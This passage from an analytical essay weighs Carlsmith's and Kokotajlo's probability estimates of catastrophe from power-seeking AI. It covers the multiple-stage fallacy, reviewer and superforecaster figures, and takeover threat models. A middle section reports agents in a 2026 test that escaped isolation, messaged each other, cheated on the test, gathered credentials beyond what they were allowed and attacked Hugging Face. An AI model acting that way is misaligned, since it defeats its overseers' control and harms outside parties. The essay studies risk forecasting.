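Carlsmith answered that AIs can hold each other in check without leaving humans any power. People compete with one another, yet chimpanzees are still at their mercy. He imagined powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. None can dominate the others, but people can no longer compete with any of them. Widespread misalignment wouldn't be a coincidence, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. To make one misaligned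 system beat another, people would have to give it more resources and autonomy while keeping it under control. But he found it reassuring that, with many AIs and a slower take-off, there would probably be complicated bargaining between humans and AIs rather than a single bloc of AIs against humanity.

Kokotajlo cited the pandemic as evidence of incompetence, while Aschenbrenner cited it as evidence that society is too cautious about new technology. Authorities had suspended a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country had run trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, even though these might have brought vaccines forward by six months or more. Carlsmith thought this helpful but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

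The two readings of the pandemic are compatible, because excessive caution can be a form of incompetence. But the caution came from agencies with the power to forbid new medicines, and no American agency had similar power over AI in 2021. In September 2026, the Trump administration was still largely resisting binding regulation, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

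The first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected to the comparison with climate change because almost anyone can emit carbon, but few organisations will be able to build APS systems, which should make restraint easier. This reviewer also expected warning shots to lead to corrections, and gave the high-impact failures premise a probability of only 10%. Carlsmith expects the number of capable developers to grow over time unless somebody prevents it, and evidence from 2026 favours his view. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as OpenAI's own at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

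### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation for METR, describes the attack as an offshoot of this cheating. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate it, said in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

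If the systems of 2026 count as APS systems, the attack refutes Kokotajlo's suggestion that early arrival would mean no warning shots. By December 2021 he had apparently settled on the weaker claim that there were many ways not to get *suitable* ones, which is harder to test. The agents gathered credentials and access that nobody had meant them to have, but mostly to score well on a test, and Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a progress report for June, METR (2026) had said that it knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The attack was therefore a warning about what agents will do to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems are biding their time to take over.

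It also involved a different route to real-world influence from the one in Kokotajlo's race argument. OpenAI had not rushed the main model to market, because it was an internal model that the company never intended to release. Carlsmith calls this route "unintentional deployment", in which a system escapes from a test and gains influence outside it.

The evidence for Aschenbrenner's view is mixed. Humans stopped the agents without needing missiles. But hundreds of agents with separate tasks had cooperated on their own initiative, which he had thought would be particularly hard. Because most of them were copies of one model, this is little evidence about whether rival states' systems would cooperate.

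OpenAI's handling of the early signs fits Kokotajlo's low opinion of institutions. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, and within days the agents found a new way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company failed to act on several warnings.

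### The responses

OpenAI withdrew the model, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and tightened the isolation of its tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company might have to slow development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but each does better by not doing so. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

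This resembles the situation Carlsmith described, in which developers understand the danger and still find it hard to stop. It doesn't prove that releasing Astra was unsafe, and OpenAI says it had strengthened its safeguards partly with that model in mind. The repairs fit both Carlsmith's expectation that serious incidents would lead companies to change their practices and Kokotajlo's expectation that the changes would merely patch over the problem. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing whether later models are better aligned or only better contained.

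Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. He added that companies should use the extra time to put in place serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing, and that it would soon explain how it planned to contribute.

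These changes of pace show that a leading company will sometimes slow down without a binding agreement with its rivals, which counts against the bleakest version of the race argument. But a temporary slowdown achieves little if the company doesn't use the time to make its systems safer. Adler's complaint about missing controls fits Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction that people would respond to warning shots with patches and short delays.

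The US government has conceded less. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios quoted him as adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Carlsmith and Kokotajlo both feared this competitive pressure, which here operates between states. It is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's expectation that society would take extraordinary steps to stay safe.

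Carlsmith thought that frightening incidents might lead to international agreements, and *AI 2040* depends on such an agreement. Bessent's reason for refusing to pause would be much weaker if China agreed to pause too and each country could verify that the other had done so.

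## From six probabilities to 65 percent

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives 5.1%, and multiplying Kokotajlo's gives 43.5%, about 8.5 times as much. The table shows how Carlsmith's total changes if he adopts Kokotajlo's probabilities one at a time, starting with the one that makes the most difference.

| Premise changed | From | To | Multiplies the total by | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
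| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.4 | 12.2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 1.9 | 22.9% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.4 | 31.7% |
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 | 42.2% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 43.5% |

Substituting Kokotajlo's answer to the timelines premise alone would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.1%, a factor of 1.2. The two men argued a lot about dates, but this premise covers only whether anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070, so an arrival in 2030 counts the same as one in 2065. An early date matters mainly through the later premises, because Kokotajlo thought it would leave less time for alignment research and fewer useful warnings. If he had shared Carlsmith's dates, he would presumably have given lower answers to those premises too, so the factor of 1.2 understates the importance of timelines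 by an unknown amount.

Carlsmith did not put much weight on his exact figure. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Kokotajlo's product is above that range.

### Why Kokotajlo didn't report 43.5%

In a comment on Carlsmith's post sharing the reviews, Kokotajlo included a chart of the probabilities implied by his six answers. He added that his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic" for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy.

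The gap between Kokotajlo's six answers and his 65% estimate is large. If all the risk comes from APS systems that people can build by 2070, and there is a 77% chance that they can be built, an overall risk of 65% implies a risk of about 84% if they can be built (65 divided by 77). His five later answers multiply to only 57%.

Open Philanthropy's form, at least in the version that Eli Lifland completed, asked only about scenarios in which all six premises are true. If Kokotajlo answered that question, risks outside the premises can't explain the difference, and he must have thought some of his own answers too low. Small errors would be enough. Five answers of about 89% give a product of 57%, and five of about 97% give 84%. Few people can reliably tell 89% from 97% on a question like this, yet the choice changes the total by more than 20 percentage points.

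### The multiple-stage fallacy

Suppose a politician has to win six contests in a row to become a party's candidate. There is a 50% chance that the politician is a strong campaigner, who wins each contest with 90% probability, and a 50% chance that they are a weak one, who wins each with 10% probability. The chance of winning all six is 27%. Anyone who wins the first contest is probably strong, so the chance of winning the second is 82%, the third 89%, and each of the others about 90%, provided the politician has won all the earlier ones. Before the voting starts, the chance of winning any particular contest is 50%, but multiplying six of these together gives only 1.6% because it treats the contests as independent.

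Multiplying the probabilities is valid, because the chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. But the result is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities, and it leaves out any route to the outcome that skips a step. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and knew that his total was a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. The dispute is about whether people can really imagine that four alarming things have happened and then judge how likely the fifth is.

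Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was mostly a product of the format. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at each step, so the probability they give an argument with *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had offered a shorter version with three premises, and Soares noted that 5% falls between the two values.

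He also tested himself on both versions. For the three premises he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the lower result as a sign that the format had affected him too, and thought the true risk was above 77%.

The 5% estimate falls between 1.6% and 12.5%, but this is weak evidence because many honest estimates would fall there too. Soares's test on himself is more informative, but it suggests a modest bias of 8 percentage points. Carlsmith's short version also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but this doesn't settle the matter because he deliberately made the two versions agree.

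Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many independent steps. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should multiply the probabilities. In other cases a hidden factor links the steps, as the politician's skill does in the example above, and a good argument should make that factor a premise. He suggested that a fast take-off or general incompetence might link his own premises. But he saw no obvious connection between how easy alignment is and either how soon APS systems arrive or how well society responds.

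Disempowerment is the premise that contributes most to the gap between Carlsmith and Kokotajlo. Soares thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this and said he had been thinking of revising his 40% to reflect a closer link between the two outcomes. The charge of poor conditioning seems strongest here. By the time the premise applies, people have deployed misaligned systems and failed to prevent enormous damage, which is evidence that they will keep failing. This evidence doesn't establish 95%, because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and several separate failures could add up to it.

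### Does survival need an explanation too?

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a series of ways things could turn out fine. Soares said this didn't help, because any one of the six ways is enough for survival, so the format still favours a low estimate of risk. He wanted an argument in which *survival* requires several things at once. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%.

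Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival requires all three. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and people might survive with less than 20 years. The 22.5% leaves out these cases, just as Carlsmith's 5% leaves out catastrophes in which one of his premises is false.

Lifland, who later worked with Kokotajlo on forecasts, made a related objection in his review. He compared the problem to a board game in which players aim for a position from which they can expect to win. Humanity similarly needs to reach a state in which *nobody* deploys a system that would disempower it. Lifland thought readers of Carlsmith's premises could easily focus on whether a particular set of systems will take over and forget how many developers there may be. Very high probabilities may then seem overconfident to them even if correct. Carlsmith agreed that his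 report could say more about the need for such a state, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

Ben Garfinkel's experience suggests the format affects optimists too. His answers multiply to 0.4%, and in a comment on the post of reviews he said he was a little surprised by how small this was, as he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downwards even if the argument does have many steps, and Carlsmith agreed this was possible.

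Garfinkel's direct guess was perhaps five times the product of his answers, while Kokotajlo's was only 1.5 times the product of his. Corrections of this size matter, but both are much smaller than the 8.5-fold gap between Kokotajlo's product and Carlsmith's. The fallacy could explain most of that gap only if it had lowered Carlsmith's answers much more than Kokotajlo's.

### The dispute in 2025

The argument resumed in 2025 under *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had named the multiple-stage fallacy, cited Carlsmith's 5% as an example of people choosing a conclusion because it sounded moderate. He mocked the estimate for including only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

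Another commenter pointed out that the 80% was for *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, a much narrower category than agentic AI, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter put the premise at 90% or perhaps 95%, since another kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. The commenter still agreed that the report suffered from the fallacy and was "importantly wrong". Someone else thought 90% was too low and offered to bet on it, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive.

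Yudkowsky picked one of the least important numbers. Raising the probability of the incentives premise from 80% to 100% increases Carlsmith's total only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Commenters also argued about whether the report's errors had been obvious. One compared the report to a mathematical proof with a flaw that nobody notices until someone finds a counterexample, and said people can learn from having missed it. Another replied that correct predictions made in advance deserve credit, but that calling something obvious afterwards adds nothing to them. Soares and Kokotajlo did make their criticisms in 2021, but it is too early to know whether they were right about the overall probability. Carlsmith's 5% estimate is for a catastrophe by 2070, and events so far have mainly tested his premises about timelines and incentives.

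### Two arguments that avoid the six steps

In April 2021 Kokotajlo offered a simpler check on Carlsmith's 5%. He halved the chance of APS systems by 2035, because he put the risk of catastrophe at about 50% if they came that early. His own estimate for such early systems was 60%, which gives a 30% risk of catastrophe. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance of early systems below 30%, but he expected Carlsmith to accept at least 10%. Even 10% gives a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2035, so the total risk by 2070 would have to be higher.

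The check depends on a 50% risk from early APS systems, which Carlsmith rejected. His own six answers imply a risk of only 7.9% given APS systems, averaged over all dates up to 2070, and he could allow that early systems are more dangerous without going as high as 50%. But the check still makes his 5% total harder to defend. In December, in an exercise he partly distrusted, he arrived at about a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030. To keep the total at 5%, he would have to put the risk from those systems at no more than 25%, even if later ones carried no risk.

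The check also fits badly with Kokotajlo's later estimate of 65%. A 60% chance of arrival by 2035 and a 50% risk of catastrophe contribute 30 percentage points. His review gave a 77% chance of arrival by 2070, which leaves 17 points for arrivals after 2035. Even if all of those led to catastrophe, the total would be 47%. To reach 65%, the risk for arrivals by 2035 would have to be at least 80%. Perhaps he became more pessimistic during 2021, or perhaps he chose a modest figure in April because it was enough to challenge Carlsmith.

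His other shortcut was the argument from minimal deference to pessimists. Carlsmith's summary of the review gives only its name, so this version is a reconstruction. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the most worried researchers are right, and they put the risk at 90%. Your own estimate should then be at least 9%, even if you think there is no risk when they are wrong. If you use Carlsmith's 5% for the case where they are wrong, the weighted average is 13.5%.

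Carlsmith suggested something similar to Soares, as an alternative to the six premises. It starts with the chance of human-level AI by 2070, then multiplies this by the chance that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what follows and by the risk if they are. Carlsmith's 65% for the first, with 10% and 90% for the others, gives a total risk of at least about 6%.

This kind of averaging affects low estimates much more than high ones. Giving 10% weight to someone who sees no risk lowers 5% only to 4.5%, while giving the same weight to someone at 90% nearly triples it. The argument is therefore a serious challenge to 5%, but it gives little support to 65%. To reach 65% this way, Carlsmith would have to give the pessimists a weight of about 71%, far more than a minimal weight. He could also question the 10% weight. He had already tried to allow for other people's opinions, and he noted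 that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### The other reviewers and the superforecasters

The estimates in the twelve public reviews range from the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's figure of above 77%. Seven are below Carlsmith's 5%, and the median is about 3%. Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree and others for their varied backgrounds, so the median can't be taken as the expert view.

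In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. The next table splits the six premises into two groups of three. The middle columns show the product of each person's answers within each group, and the last column shows their overall estimate.

| | APS systems are feasible, incentives are strong and alignment is hard | Catastrophe follows, given the first three premises | Overall estimate |
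|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 90% | above 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 52% | 84% | 65% |
| Lifland | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 42% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 4% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.015% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first half of the argument twice the probability Carlsmith did, which put them close to Kokotajlo. They disagreed with both men about what would happen next. They gave high-impact failures 25%, disempowerment 5%, and even the claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe only 40%. Kokotajlo's case against them therefore depends almost entirely on whether people can contain misaligned systems once they exist, and hardly at all on timelines. Other reviewers reached low totals for different reasons. The philosopher David Wallace, for example, thought high-impact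 failures 95% likely and disempowerment 75% likely, but he gave only a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070, and his total was 2%.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The gap may be another case of the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also arise because the median of a group's overall estimates need not equal the product of its medians. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether the products of their own probabilities differed from their intuitive estimates. Carlsmith says it added this question because of concern about the fallacy.

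Some of the spread may come from reviewers understanding "disempowerment" differently. On Open Philanthropy's form, Garfinkel said he found it hard to give a probability because he couldn't picture the outcome. He asked about the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that the answer would depend on whether the emulations count as human and, if not, on how deliberately people had handed over power. His edge case was a gradual handover through voluntary trade that most people, on reflection, would not have wanted. Someone who counts such outcomes has a reason to give a higher probability than someone who imagines only a violent takeover.

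Carlsmith moved his estimates only somewhat towards those of the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-range questions like these, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would see less risk than he did.

### Later estimates

By then Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%. His May 2022 note gives no new figures for the premises, but raising the probability of disempowerment alone from 40% to 80% would have brought the total to 10.3%. Kokotajlo has stayed close to his original figure. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, a broader outcome than the one in Carlsmith's report and one with no 2070 deadline.

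Events have also changed what the original answers imply. If the best systems of 2026 count as APS systems, and if the money that companies spend on them shows strong incentives to build them, the first two premises are true. Carlsmith's remaining four answers from 2021 then give a risk of 9.9%, and Kokotajlo's give 63%.
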